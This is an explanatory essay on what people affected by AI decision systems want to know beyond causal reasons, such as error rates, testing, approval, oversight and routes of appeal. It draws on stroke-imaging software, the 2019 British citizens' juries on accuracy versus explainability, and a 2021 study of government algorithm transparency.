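# What people want to know about AI decisions besides the reasons for them

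## Causal reasons and the other things a person can be told

An AI decision system is software that makes or advises on a decision, such as a diagnosis, a shortlist or a loan, about a person called the decision subject. Often someone else, such as a radiologist, recruiter or bank clerk, operates the system and sees the output first, and the decision subject hears of it from them, if at all. The hospital, employer or bank can tell the decision subject why the system produced its result, and also how often it makes mistakes, who tested and approved it, which member of staff can overrule it and where to complain. Explainable AI, the research on how to make such systems understandable, has mostly dealt with the reasons for a result. Fewer researchers have asked what else people want to know, and most of their evidence comes from surveys and deliberations about invented cases.

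The definition also covers systems that only advise. In its glossary of digital health terms, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) places "assistive" AI, which offers suggestions to a human decision-maker, on a spectrum with "autonomous" AI, which acts without human intervention. The medical example here is assistive.

### One patient's scan

NHS England's *‘Life-changing’ AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) describes Jean Hines, 83, who collapsed at home and went to the Royal Berkshire Hospital. Staff scanned her on arrival with support from Brainomix 360 Stroke software, and the scan showed a major stroke. Within 25 minutes of reaching the emergency department, she was in an ambulance to Oxford for a thrombectomy, a procedure to remove the clot from a blocked brain artery. Every stroke service in England that regularly admits patients has some kind of AI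 decision support.

Most likely once the emergency is over, a patient in that position could ask which features of the scan led to the result, how often the software is wrong, who tested it and on whom, who approved it, which doctor checks it, what data it used and how to object. Of the answers, only the features of the scan would be a causal reason for the result.

One module of the software, e-ASPECTS, scores a plain CT scan for early stroke damage. *Assessing the eligibility of Brainomix e-ASPECTS for acute stroke imaging* (Dorochowicz, Kacała and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The software corrects for the tilt of the head and outlines the regions that one of the main brain arteries supplies. A machine-learning classifier then labels each region as ischaemic (short of blood) or normal. The score starts at 10 and drops by one point for each ischaemic region, so a patient with a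 score of 7 could learn which three regions lowered it. A fuller causal answer would also have to explain what in the image led the classifier to label those regions ischaemic.

For the error rates, Dorochowicz and colleagues compared the software with radiologists on 895 scans from Wrocław in Poland.

| | Radiologist: damage | Radiologist: no damage |
|---|---|---|
| Software: damage | 405 | 20 |
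| Software: no damage | 13 | 457 |

Accuracy is the share of all scans on which the software matched the radiologist: (405 + 457) / 895, or 96.3%. Sensitivity is the share of damaged brains that it caught: 405 / 418, or 96.9%. Specificity is the share of undamaged brains that it rightly left unflagged: 457 / 477, or 95.8%. (The paper's abstract has the sensitivity and specificity swapped.)

A patient whose scan is flagged also needs to know the chance that the flag is right. In Wrocław that chance was 405 out of 425, or 95.3%, but nearly half of the scans there showed damage. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same in a hospital where only one scan in ten showed damage, a flag would be right 72% of the time. Of 1,000 patients, about 97 of the 100 with damage would be flagged, along with about 38 of the 900 without it. *RAPID CTA versus JLK LVO for large vessel occlusion detection*,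 a comparison of two other stroke products, includes a warning that accuracy can vary with the prevalence of the disease and the patient population, and may not carry over from controlled tests to routine practice.

The Wrocław figures probably overstate the software's accuracy as well. The radiologists could see its output while they did their own scoring, and Dorochowicz and colleagues acknowledge that this may have brought the two sets of scores closer together. An earlier evaluation they cite, also of consecutive patients with suspected stroke, found accuracy of 77% and sensitivity below 60%. The table also leaves out 85 scans that the software did not score, usually because the patient had moved. If thrombectomy required a score of at least 6, a common rule that newer trials have begun to loosen, the software alone would have misclassified four patients, two in each direction. Those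 four are 0.4% of the whole group, but 11.4% of the 35 patients whom either the software or the radiologist scored below 6.

An error rate is also specific to a task. Detecting a blocked large artery is a different task from scoring damage. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion* pools 11 studies of detection with 10,937 patients and finds a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%, with wide differences between the studies.

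A much larger evaluation, of English patients, measured treatment instead. In *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*, Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues followed 107 hospitals, 26 of which received the Brainomix software for the study. The share of stroke patients who had a thrombectomy rose from 2.3% to 4.6% at those 26 hospitals and from 1.6% to 2.6% at the others, more than two-thirds of which were using some stroke AI by the end. An evaluation body and clinicians independent of the company ran the analyses, although four of the authors work for Brainomix. A patient could learn from the study that hospitals with the software treat more people, but not whether the software read her own scan correctly.

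*A clinician's quick‑start guide to implementing digital health innovations in the NHS* (Mukherjee, Shergill and Ang, 2026) traces the approval history of a stroke-imaging product that its references identify as Brainomix's. The product is a Class IIa medical device, on a scale of risk from I to III. Makers of Class I devices may certify their own products, but for Class IIa an outside organisation, known as an Approved Body, must carry out an audit. The product gained the European CE mark in 2017 and the British equivalent, the UKCA mark, in 2024. Its stated purpose is to "support, not replace" clinicians' judgement.

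NICE, the body that advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, says hospitals may use the Brainomix software and two competing products while they gather more evidence, but only with review by a healthcare professional. The NICE committee found no eligible evidence on how accurate the software is when a professional also reviews the scan. A hospital can therefore truthfully promise a patient that a doctor checks every result, but it can tell her little about how many errors the doctor catches.

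The patient can also be told what happened to her data. In Wrocław, the images went to the company's cloud servers under a pseudonym. In England, Nagaratnam and colleagues used data from the national stroke register, which has legal approval to collect each patient's clinical details without explicit consent. Much less is documented about contestability, the practical possibility of challenging a decision and obtaining a review. Mukherjee and colleagues, writing for clinicians and developers, list the documents a product needs in a table, with an owner and a signatory for each, but the table has no entry for a patient who disputes a reading.

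### Causal reasons and assurance information

A causal reason is whatever in the input or the model produced an outcome, or whatever would have had to differ for another outcome. The second half of that definition comes from the counterfactual theory of causation, in which C caused E if E would not have happened without C. In the survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017; journal version 2019), Miller recommends Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's formal version of the theory, which he informally describes as having three conditions: the cause and the outcome both occurred; the outcome would not have occurred if the cause had had other values; and the cause contains nothing irrelevant. Suppose a scan is flagged because the software marked three regions as abnormal. Relabeling one of them as normal would not remove the flag, but relabeling all three would. The cause of the flag is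 then the three regions together, and it does not include a fourth region that looked normal.

Causal reasons can also be contrastive. Miller reports from the literature that people seldom want to know only why something happened; they want to know why it happened rather than something else they expected. He calls the actual event the fact and the expected one the foil. The answer to "Why 7 rather than 10?" is that three regions looked ischaemic, while the answer to "Why 7 rather than 4?" is that the other regions looked normal. The reason changes with the foil, even though the score is the same. A foil is a different outcome, whereas the counterfactual in a theory of causation is a different cause.

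Assurance information is about how someone has checked a system and keeps it under control. It includes test results, verification, certification, safety measures and oversight. In the stroke case, the error rates, the approvals, the doctor's review and a working procedure for objections all belong here. A statement about data fits this category less well. If a hospital tells the patient that the software had only the images, it limits what the causes could have been without naming one.

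A test result does not meet the counterfactual condition for a causal reason. If nobody in Wrocław had counted the errors, the software would still have marked the same regions on the same scan. The result also fails as a contrastive explanation, because the software has the same sensitivity whether or not it flags this patient, so its sensitivity cannot explain why it did one rather than the other. The test result has its own causes, including the training data, the scanners and the radiologists' view of the software's output. The training data also helped produce the reading of this patient's scan, which may be why people confuse the two. A test can be a cause when the question is different. If a hospital bought the software because it did well in trials, the trials are part of the reason the hospital used any software on the scan.

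### Verification, validation, testing, audit and certification

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes AI assurance as ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate" the trustworthiness of AI systems. The terms for particular kinds of checking are easy to confuse, partly because different professions use them differently.

Verification is checking that the developers built the system to its specification. For e-ASPECTS, an engineer would confirm that the score falls by one point for each marked region, and that the software withholds its findings on ischaemia when it detects bleeding.

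Validation means checking that the system works for its intended use on the patients staff will use it on. In this case, those are patients who arrive with a suspected stroke, some with old strokes or blurred scans. Software can meet its specification and still fail this check. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, the FDA has warned that AI developers often say "validation" when they mean data curation or model tuning, so a patient who hears that a system is "validated" has reason to ask which meaning is intended.

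Testing means running the system on cases and comparing its output with a known or expected answer, as in the Wrocław table. It provides evidence for both verification and validation.

In an audit, someone, ideally an outsider, checks a system and its records against set criteria. The Approved Body's review of the stroke software is an example. The roadmap describes auditing as "independently verifying" trustworthiness. This is a broader use of "verify" than the engineer's.

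Certification is a formal statement that something meets a standard, and its value depends on what is certified. The UKCA mark concerns the stroke product itself. The roadmap covers certificates for the people who assure AI systems and for the methods they use, but not the certification of AI products. The UK government says that the quality of existing certificates of competence in AI assurance is hard to determine, and that no organisation accredited by the national accreditation service issues any of them.

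### Why research on explainable AI concentrated on causes

Miller's survey is the usual historical reference. He complained that researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and he reviewed more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to give them a better basis. That literature is mostly about how people explain events and behaviour to one another, so Miller defined an explanation as an answer to a why-question and took explainable AI to be about the "underlying causes" of decisions. He acknowledged non-causal accounts of explanation but left them out of his survey's scope. He also distinguished explanation from justification, which shows why a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system reached it. Much assurance information is closer to justification than to explanation in his sense.

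One of his four main findings is that "probabilities probably don't matter." This finding concerns people who want to know why an event occurred, and who find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying unless a cause comes with it. Although error rates are probabilities, the finding is not evidence that patients are indifferent to how often a system fails.

Convenience played a part too. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, credit Miller with popularising the approach and describe the large effort that followed to build algorithms that give causal explanations. Most such methods trace the path from input to output. Researchers often judge them by fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the algorithm did, and often without asking users to evaluate them.

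Gyevnar and colleagues asked 54 participants to explain the behaviour of vehicles in 14 driving scenarios and 382 others to rate the explanations. The raters preferred explanations of what a car was trying to achieve to explanations of what would have changed its behaviour. This study offered a wider choice of explanations, but all of them were about why the car acted as it did. Raters could not choose to see the car's safety record instead, so the study does not show whether they would have.

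### Three questions that studies run together

A person affected by an AI decision may want to know why it was made, whether to rely on the system, or who is accountable for it. Causal reasons address the first question. Error rates and validation help answer the second, and information about approvals, oversight and routes of appeal helps mainly with the third. Writers disagree over whether anything beyond the causal reasons should be called an "explanation", but the three questions are distinct under either usage.

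Much of the field has assumed that explaining why an AI system made a decision will also settle whether people rely on it. Miller describes the working hypothesis that more transparent systems let users understand them, and that users who understand them will trust them. He also notes that if the aim is trust, a convincing explanation may work better than the true one, and the explainer and the listener then want different things.

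Regulators also combine these questions. In April 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) circulated a draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), in which "explainability" includes both how a device makes decisions and why those decisions are "appropriate and trustworthy" in the clinic. IMDRF lists a lack of explanation of the probability of error among the risks to manage. The FDA describes explainability more narrowly in its glossary, as primarily meant to answer "Why". A survey that asks patients whether they want an AI system to be "explainable" could therefore be measuring demand for quite different things. British citizens' juries voting on an AI system for stroke weighed accuracy against explanation, which at least separates whether people can rely on a system from the reasons for its decisions.

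Answering one of these questions may leave the others unanswered. The stroke software could display exactly the regions behind its score and still miss four strokes in ten, or it could miss almost none and give no reasons. In either case the patient would not yet know whom to hold responsible, because responsibility is divided. In Mukherjee and colleagues' table, the manufacturer owns the technical file, the Approved Body assures it, the hospital's clinical governance signs off the safety case, and a data protection officer signs off the handling of data. Each of them is responsible for a document, while the professional who reviews a patient's scan is responsible for reading it. NICE advises that professional to be cautious about changing a finding because of the software.

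## The British citizens' juries on accuracy and explanation

In early 2019, 36 people on two citizens' juries, in Coventry and Manchester, each spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. In a citizens' jury, a small cross-section of the public hears expert witnesses, discusses the evidence and votes on a policy question. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, commissioned the juries with a patient-safety research centre at the University of Manchester. In 2018 the UK government had asked the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to write guidance on explaining AI decisions to the people affected. The ICO first wanted to know what those people expected, and it thought the subject too complex for a survey or a focus group.

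### Two juries, four scenarios and three invented systems

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers advertised for jurors on a job website in both cities and on a volunteering website in Coventry. From 451 applicants, they chose 18 people per city to match the English census by age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and paid each juror £500. They also tried to match public opinion. Of the 36 jurors, 23 (64%) were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems improve, the same percentage as among adults in a national survey for the Royal Society of Arts (RSA). However, all the jurors had volunteered, and 32 came through the job website.

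The Jefferson Center, the American organisation that developed citizens' juries in the 1970s, supplied the facilitators. The Coventry jury met from 18 to 22 February and the Manchester jury from 25 February to 1 March. Both followed the same programme and used the same materials. On the first two days the jurors heard from a statistician about the trade-off, from a lawyer about data protection, and from two advocates. Andre Freitas, a computer scientist, argued for putting accuracy first, and Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, argued for explanation. On the third and fourth days another computer scientist, Allan Tucker, described how AI would work in four scenarios.

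In the stroke scenario, an NHS system used symptoms, medical history and brain scans to decide whether a patient had had a stroke, and how severe it was. In the kidney scenario, a system sorted patients waiting for a transplant by their risk of rejecting the organ, and only low-risk patients would have priority. In the recruitment scenario, a private company's system shortlisted applicants who were likely to become high-performing employees. In the criminal justice scenario, a police system picked out people charged with minor offences who could enter a rehabilitation programme instead of going to court.

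Each organisation could choose between the same three systems. System A followed "if-then" rules written by human experts, so anyone could trace its reasoning, but it was right only 75% of the time, less often than a human expert. System B was a random forest, a machine-learning model that combines many decision trees. It was right 85% of the time, as often as a human expert, and could identify which features mattered but not how. System C, a deep neural network, was right 95% of the time, more often than the expert, but gave no explanation. The organisers invented these figures to give jurors a clear choice. "Explanation" meant causal reasons. The systems did not differ in who had tested, approved or supervised them.

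### The votes

After discussing each scenario, the jurors voted anonymously for a system. They also said how important an explanation was for the person affected, and how much it would matter if the organisation chose system C and gave almost no explanation.

| Jurors, out of 36 | Stroke | Kidney matching | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose A (75%, full explanation) | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
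| Chose B (85%, partial explanation) | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| Chose C (95%, no explanation) | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |
| Called an explanation very or fairly important | 10 | 13 | 24 | 26 |
| Said its absence would matter very much or quite a lot | 9 | 4 | 22 | 26 |

The unexplained system won overwhelmingly in both healthcare scenarios and lost in the other two. Some of the jurors who chose it for healthcare still valued explanations. For kidney matching, 13 jurors called an explanation at least fairly important, but only three voted for a system that offered one, so at least ten gave up an explanation they valued in exchange for accuracy. By the same calculation, at least five did so for stroke.

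The result for recruitment is less reliable than the total suggests. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose system B, while the Manchester jurors split evenly among the three systems. Both juries had heard the same evidence. People who deliberate together for a week influence one another, so the votes are closer to two observations than to 36 independent ones. The two juries largely agreed on the other three scenarios, which makes those results more credible.

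On the fifth day, the jurors considered AI decisions in general. None thought every AI decision should come with an explanation, and only one wanted explanations where a human would not normally give one. Most jurors wanted AI explanations to resemble human ones in situations where people usually explain their decisions.

### The jurors' reasons

For stroke, jurors wanted a fast and correct diagnosis, and one remarked that stroke patients rarely ask how doctors reached theirs. A Coventry group compared getting a kidney match to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came out. Several jurors also thought an explanation would be of little use to patients who could not change the facts behind the decision. But the few who preferred system B for healthcare thought even a partial explanation might help someone avoid a second stroke or improve their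 chances of getting a kidney.

In recruitment, accuracy seemed less important because jurors doubted that a job had a single best candidate. A rejected applicant could also use the reasons for the decision to do better next time. In criminal justice, jurors wanted explanations as proof that the system was not biased and as a basis for a conversation between the police and the offender. One juror doubted that AI could judge anything as abstract as the potential to reoffend. Others pointed out that human decisions are often biased too and hoped that AI would help.

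Van der Veer and colleagues found that accountability came up only in the healthcare scenarios. A Coventry group asked of system C, "who is responsible if the diagnosis is wrong with fatal consequences?" In the kidney scenario, one juror objected that there would be no recourse after a mistake, and another thought an explanation was relevant only if a case went wrong and led to an enquiry. Causal reasons cannot answer the Coventry group's question, which arose in one of the scenarios where jurors were most willing to give up such reasons. These remarks came from a few people, and nobody counted how many others shared the concern.

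The ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report*, published in June 2019, lists seven features of a situation that may affect how much an explanation matters and what it is for:

- how urgent the decision is;
- how serious its consequences are;
- whether the person can change the factors behind it;
- how much room there is for bias;
- how much room there is for interpretation, or whether safety and accuracy testing has limited it;
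- whether the data come from a scientific process or from social life;
- whether the person receiving the explanation has expertise in the field.

The ICO drew this list from four scenarios, which are too few to separate seven factors. The stroke and recruitment scenarios, for example, differ on nearly all of them. The votes do show, however, that urgency alone cannot explain the preference for system C. Jurors considered speed essential for stroke but not for kidney matching, according to *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, a project page from HeRC, one of the Manchester research centres involved. The two votes were still almost identical. The seriousness of the decision cannot explain the preference alone either, because criminal charges and strokes are both serious and the jurors treated them in opposite ways.

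### How the design may have shaped the votes

The most basic objection is that the choice was artificial, since an accurate system may also be explainable. The ICO concedes that some experts, including people at its own industry meetings, consider the trade-off a false dichotomy. Van der Veer and colleagues note that simple models in healthcare are sometimes as accurate as complex ones, in which case patients need not give up either accuracy or explanation. The ICO kept the trade-off because it wanted a clear choice and expected accurate but opaque systems to become more common.

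A second problem with the trade-off is that the jurors compared the accuracy of systems, while in practice a doctor or a recruiter often makes the final decision. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* argues that people work badly with an accurate system that gives no reasons, which can make final decisions worse. One Coventry juror likewise wrote that if a machine is almost always right and never explains itself, doctors will sometimes follow it when it is wrong. A hospital that bought system C might therefore get less than 95% accuracy in its final decisions.

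Because the accuracy figures were fixed, we also can't tell from the votes how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation. Most jurors preferred ten more percentage points of accuracy to a partial explanation of a stroke diagnosis, but they might have voted differently if the gap had been two points. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues later used a choice-based survey to study such preferences in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021).

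A single accuracy figure can also mislead. Suppose 95 out of 100 people charged with minor offences would not reoffend. A system that predicted nobody would reoffend would be 95% accurate but useless for choosing who needs rehabilitation. In stroke care, a missed stroke and a false alarm each count as one error, although their consequences are very different.

McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, reanalyses the juries using additional metrics and other possible forms of explanation. The central concept is ambivalence, which ordinarily means being drawn in two directions at once. On this reading, the official account makes the preference for accuracy look clearer than it was, and the findings might have been different. The kidney votes fit this idea well, since at least ten jurors valued an explanation but voted for the system without one. A vote for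 one of three systems records only the consideration that prevailed. Because McGrath did not put new options to new jurors, the analysis supports a different reading of the votes but does not establish how people would have voted on different terms.

The ICO also acknowledges that the juries may have overemphasised accuracy and that jurors received no information about robustness, meaning how well a system works when conditions change or someone tampers with it. HeRC reports that one of the jurors' own first fears about AI was that it could be hacked.

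A much later American study suggests why the omission matters. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 people about automated decisions in health insurance, hiring, prison sentencing and mortgages. Each participant considered one scenario and made a series of choices, such as between less bias and better protection against manipulation. Participants tended to see a manipulated result as inaccurate. If the British jurors thought the same way, they may have assumed that the "95% accurate" figure accounted for attacks and unusual cases when it did not.

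Another objection came from some people at the ICO's industry meetings, who doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined receiving a wrong diagnosis themselves. The ICO accepts that its questions may have encouraged jurors to think of the majority for whom the system was right.

*A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports on five three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the UK and the US, using materials inspired by the British juries. Several participants did imagine themselves among the 5% whom the most accurate system would misjudge, and some were angry. One German participant compared being misjudged to losing at poker with the best hand, and another preferred transparency to accuracy because they might be in that 5%.

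The objection is weaker than it looks, because a less accurate system misjudges more people. System A gets 25 out of 100 decisions wrong, and system C gets five wrong. Suppose that explanations are useful only for correcting mistakes, and that nobody corrects system C's mistakes. System A would then leave fewer people with a wrong decision than system C only if its explanations led people to correct more than 20 of its 25 errors. For system B, they would have to correct more than ten of 15. A hospital could hardly do that with strokes, where treatment has to begin at once, but an employer might have time to reconsider a rejected application. Someone who does not yet know whether the system will misjudge them therefore has good reason to choose system C for stroke, and equally good reason to want an explanation after a mistake.

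The witnesses differed too. In the healthcare scenarios, the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from a support worker at the Stroke Association, a charity. In the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to them. Van der Veer and colleagues list this as a limitation, because the speakers could explain part of the contrast between healthcare and the other scenarios. It is hard to tell which way this would have shifted the jurors' views. A patient waiting for a kidney may make accuracy seem more pressing, but in the recruitment scenario, jurors wanted explanations for applicants without having heard from any.

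To guard against bias, the organisers had three outsiders review the materials, and the researchers who designed the juries did not analyse the jurors' comments. Kennedy, Steedman and Jones (2022), in *Researching Public Trust in Datafication*, doubt that such precautions can make a jury neutral. They ran a one-day jury of 12 people on trust in data systems, in which two of them were expert witnesses and the third was the facilitator. They conclude that whoever fills those roles affects what jurors decide. This is especially relevant to the ICO's juries, because the jurors could not check the 95% accuracy figure themselves.

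### What industry thought an explanation should do

In March 2019 the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute held three roundtables in London to discuss the findings. One was for data scientists and researchers, one for chief data officers and other executives, and one for data protection officers, lawyers and consultants. The private sector was heavily overrepresented, accounting for 43 of the 57 attendees counted by sector.

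The data scientists agreed with the jurors that explanations help people to challenge decisions and to change their behaviour. For those purposes, they said, an explanation has to justify the decision adequately and truthfully, which merely listing the causes does not do. An applicant might learn that a two-year gap in her employment lowered her score, but still not know whether such gaps predict poor work in this job or whether the employer had good grounds for using them. Part of the answer would have to come from validation. The data scientists, who build such systems, did not say this, since they were discussing what makes an explanation adequate, but their point shows that a request for a better explanation can become a request for evidence about the system.

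Other participants thought the need for an explanation depends on who receives it, and that a doctor might need one more than the patient. They disagreed about whether AI should meet a higher standard than people. Some called it unfair to expect more from a machine than from a manager, while others replied that human explanations are often self-serving and may be untrue. Participants also warned that too much detail could increase distrust, expose trade secrets or other people's data, and help applicants game the system.

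The executives considered cost a greater obstacle than technology. They also had trouble with the Coventry group's question about responsibility. In some organisations the legal or compliance department was responsible for the AI system, in others several departments shared responsibility, and some organisations had not assigned it to anyone. Buying a system from outside complicated this further. An organisation in that position could more easily explain what caused a decision than name the person responsible for it.

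### The hypothesis about verification and safety

In its interim report the ICO suggests that people who give up causal reasons may want something else in their place. The argument has four steps:

1. Some jurors, mainly in the healthcare and criminal justice scenarios, thought that people might not understand an explanation or might be in no state to take it in.
2. Organisations may therefore need to put reasons into plainer language, and to recognise situations in which people would rather leave the understanding to someone else.
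3. It does not follow that these people would be willing to go without any explanation at all.
4. They "may wish for other types of explanations", such as information about the verification or safety of the system.

The third step is sound, because someone can decline one kind of information without declining every kind. The fourth is a hypothesis, and the ICO presents it as one. The ICO acknowledges that the jurors had not considered what an explanation should contain, what form it should take or when it should be given. It calls for further work to match people's purposes with types of explanation, and that work led to the list of types in its later guidance.

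The votes also don't show what jurors wanted to know beyond the diagnosis, because jurors with different wishes could all choose system C for stroke. One might want no further information. Another might want the reasons once the emergency is over, as some jurors suggested. A third might be content without reasons as long as someone independent has tested the system. To tell these jurors apart, the organisers would have had to offer several versions of system C, for example with and without evidence of independent testing.

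The jurors also received some assurance information without asking for it, because each system's description included its accuracy. Hubbard (2019), summarising the result for the ICO in *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters*, wrote that in healthcare, jurors preferred to know that a decision was accurate rather than why it was made. That goes a little beyond the votes. The jurors preferred an accurate system, which is different from preferring to be told about its accuracy.

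When the jurors proposed their own ways to build confidence in AI decisions, 40% of their suggestions concerned education or public awareness, as did six of the ten they ranked highest. They suggested using schools, broadcasting and social media to cover topics such as how AI systems work, their benefits and common misconceptions. Such general knowledge would not tell a patient whether a hospital had tested its own software. The ICO's interim report does not break down the remaining 60%, so the suggestions provide little support for the hypothesis.

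The workshops by Woodruff and colleagues come closer to a test, because in some of their scenarios participants weighed accuracy against a right of appeal or human oversight as well as against explanation. Some participants said they could do without an explanation if they knew the system worked. One was satisfied with success in 19 out of 20 cases. An American participant expected not to understand the reasons anyway and chose the most accurate system, provided she could still appeal and discuss the result with someone. These are the kind of people the ICO had in mind. But other participants saw the explanation as the basis for an appeal, and a few preferred a less accurate system because its decisions would be easier to overturn. Woodruff and colleagues did not report how many people held each view.

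Citizens' juries that the RSA ran around the same time suggest that the ICO's "instead" may be wrong, and that people may want assurance information most where they also want an explanation. Participants who discussed police stop-and-search wanted human oversight and a system of accountability, and those who discussed recruitment wanted an external auditing body to set and enforce guidelines for employers. The ICO's jurors had insisted on reasons in the same fields, criminal justice and recruitment. In healthcare, the RSA participants' main concern was that AI lacked empathy.

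## What the British public wanted to know about government algorithms

In April 2021, two years after the citizens' juries, another 36 people began a month of discussions about what public bodies should tell the public about the algorithms they use. Unlike the jurors, they had a list of kinds of information to rank, including accuracy, checks, human oversight and appeals. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body that advised on data and AI, wanted to know what would most improve public understanding and trust. BritainThinks, the research firm that ran the study, published the results in *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021).

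### Four weeks and three invented algorithms

BritainThinks looked for a varied group rather than a representative one, with an even spread of high and low trust in institutions and a mix of digital skills. Twelve recruits had recently been in a situation like those under discussion: four had used a car park with number plate recognition, four had done a video job interview, and four had dealt with the police or the courts. Because of Covid restrictions, everyone took part from home, joining 90-minute video calls in groups of six and doing exercises on an online platform. Thirty-two people finished all three phases.

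In the first phase, each participant considered one invented use of an algorithm and said what they would want to know about it. In the second, participants ranked nine categories of information. BritainThinks had drawn up these categories after talking with the CDEI and the Cabinet Office and reviewing standards abroad. In the third, participants worked with moderators to design prototype notices for all three uses, then commented on the finished designs.

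In the parking example, a camera reads number plates, a computer looks for a permit or an online payment, and a warden checks any car without one. In the recruitment example, software transcribes a video interview and scores it to help a public body decide whom to meet in person. In the policing example, a local force uses past crime data to predict where and when it will need officers. Participants rated how far they trusted an algorithm with each task, and the average scores out of ten were 7.5 for parking, 4.7 for policing and 3.9 for recruitment. BritainThinks attributes the differences to how likely a bad outcome seemed and how much harm it would do.

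Before the study, hardly any participants knew that public bodies use algorithms, apart from a few who remembered the one used for A-level grades in 2020. Some gave supermarket self-checkouts as an example of algorithmic decision-making. Participants therefore formed their preferences during the study, in response to what BritainThinks showed them.

### The two tiers

The participants settled on two tiers of information. The first consists of a description of the algorithm, its purpose, and a way to find out more or ask a question, including for people who are not online. Public bodies would send this information to the people affected whenever the risk or the impact is high. Job applicants would read it in the application form, and residents would hear about the police algorithm from a leaflet and the radio. Participants considered parking low-risk but still expected a sign at the entrance.

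The second tier contains all the information, and anyone can look it up on demand. Participants liked the City of Helsinki's online register, which has short summaries that expand to show more detail. They thought a downloadable table from New York was better suited to academics.

| Category | What it covered | Individual ranking (average points) | Final place in tier two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | When the algorithm is used, how it works, what happens with the result | 1st (7.21) | 1st |
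| Purpose | Why it is used, why it is better than a human decision, what the alternatives were | 2nd (7.18) | 2nd |
| Contact | Who is responsible, how to reach them, how to appeal | 6th (4.42) | 3rd |
| Data privacy | What happens to personal data | Not offered | 4th |
| Data sets | Data used in the algorithm and to train it, data sharing, quality checks | 5th (5.12) | 5th |
| Human oversight | Who oversees the algorithm, who reviews its decisions, who intervenes if something goes wrong | 7th (3.88) | 6th |
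| Risks | Possible harm and bias, measures against them, assessments that check the algorithm | 3rd (5.82) | 7th |
| Impact | Which groups it affects and how | 4th (5.70) | 8th |
| Commercial information | Suppliers, cost, contract, openness of procurement | 9th (2.15) | 9th |
| Technicalities | Accuracy, failure rates, frequency of checks, time in use | 8th (3.52) | 10th |

The individual ranking comes from 33 people. A category received nine points for each first place and one point for each last place, so random ranking would give a category an average of five. The final order has no scores because BritainThinks based it on the whole study, including the group discussions.

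Contact rose in the ranking during those discussions as participants thought about what they would do if something went wrong. Risks fell because people disagreed about the category. Some wanted to know the risks when a lot was at stake, while others thought mentioning them would only alarm the public. One woman, whose trust in the police algorithm fell from 7 to 5 during the study, expected a list of risks to cause "upset and protest". But the category also contained the checks on the algorithm and the measures against bias, so anyone who ranked it low to avoid frightening people ranked those low too.

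### Why accuracy came last

In the final order, participants ranked "Technicalities", which included accuracy and failure rates, below information about who supplied the algorithm. This was more likely because of the label than because they cared less about how often an algorithm fails. The label came with the question "What are the technical details of the algorithm?", and many participants had only just learned what an algorithm was. Peter, a participant over 65 in the policing group, said throughout that he needed proof that the algorithm worked. At the end he still wanted to hear how successful it had been, but he considered the technical details less important. Thomas, in the parking group, also wanted to know how successful an algorithm was and ranked technicalities low.

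Early in the study, participants asked unprompted for results from pilots or earlier uses of the algorithms, and for details of when a human would be involved. The list then split this assurance information across four categories: technicalities, risks, human oversight and contact. Someone who mainly wanted to know whether anyone had tested the system could not rank that first.

Participants also wanted reassurance about quality. They assumed that the public sector could not afford the best technology, so its algorithms would be inaccurate or ineffective. One worried that government "won't be forking out the money" for sufficiently intelligent machines. BritainThinks attributes this partly to poor understanding of the technology, and recommends that public bodies include reassurance about effectiveness in what they publish. Publishing a failure rate would address the worry more directly than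 publishing the price of the contract, but it would reassure people only if the rate were low.

Some of this demand appeared indirectly in the first tier. Under "purpose", participants especially wanted to know why an algorithm is better than a human decision-maker, and a public body can't support that claim without measuring how well both perform.

None of the nine categories was the reason for a particular person's result, so the study does not show how participants would have weighed such reasons against assurance information. They came closest to asking for reasons in the recruitment example, where they wanted to know the scoring criteria to prepare for the interview and to understand the outcome. They also expected an email afterwards about how the software had assessed them.

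### Wanting everything published and reading almost none of it

Participants insisted that all the information should be available somewhere, but they expected to look at it only if they had a problem. One woman over 65 was not particularly interested in how an algorithm worked, but she wanted the fullest information to be available, especially for people who think they have been treated unfairly. This arrangement depends on people learning from the first tier that an algorithm was involved, because otherwise they have no reason to look for its details.

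The UK government's *National Data Library report executive summary*, which covers a later plan to share public data, reports that participants again wanted transparency and again warned against too much information.

Nobody measured how much people would really read. Of the four participants BritainThinks profiles, three ended by rating their likelihood of looking up more about the algorithm at 4 or 5 out of 5. But they had just been paid to discuss the subject for a month, which probably made them keener than most people.

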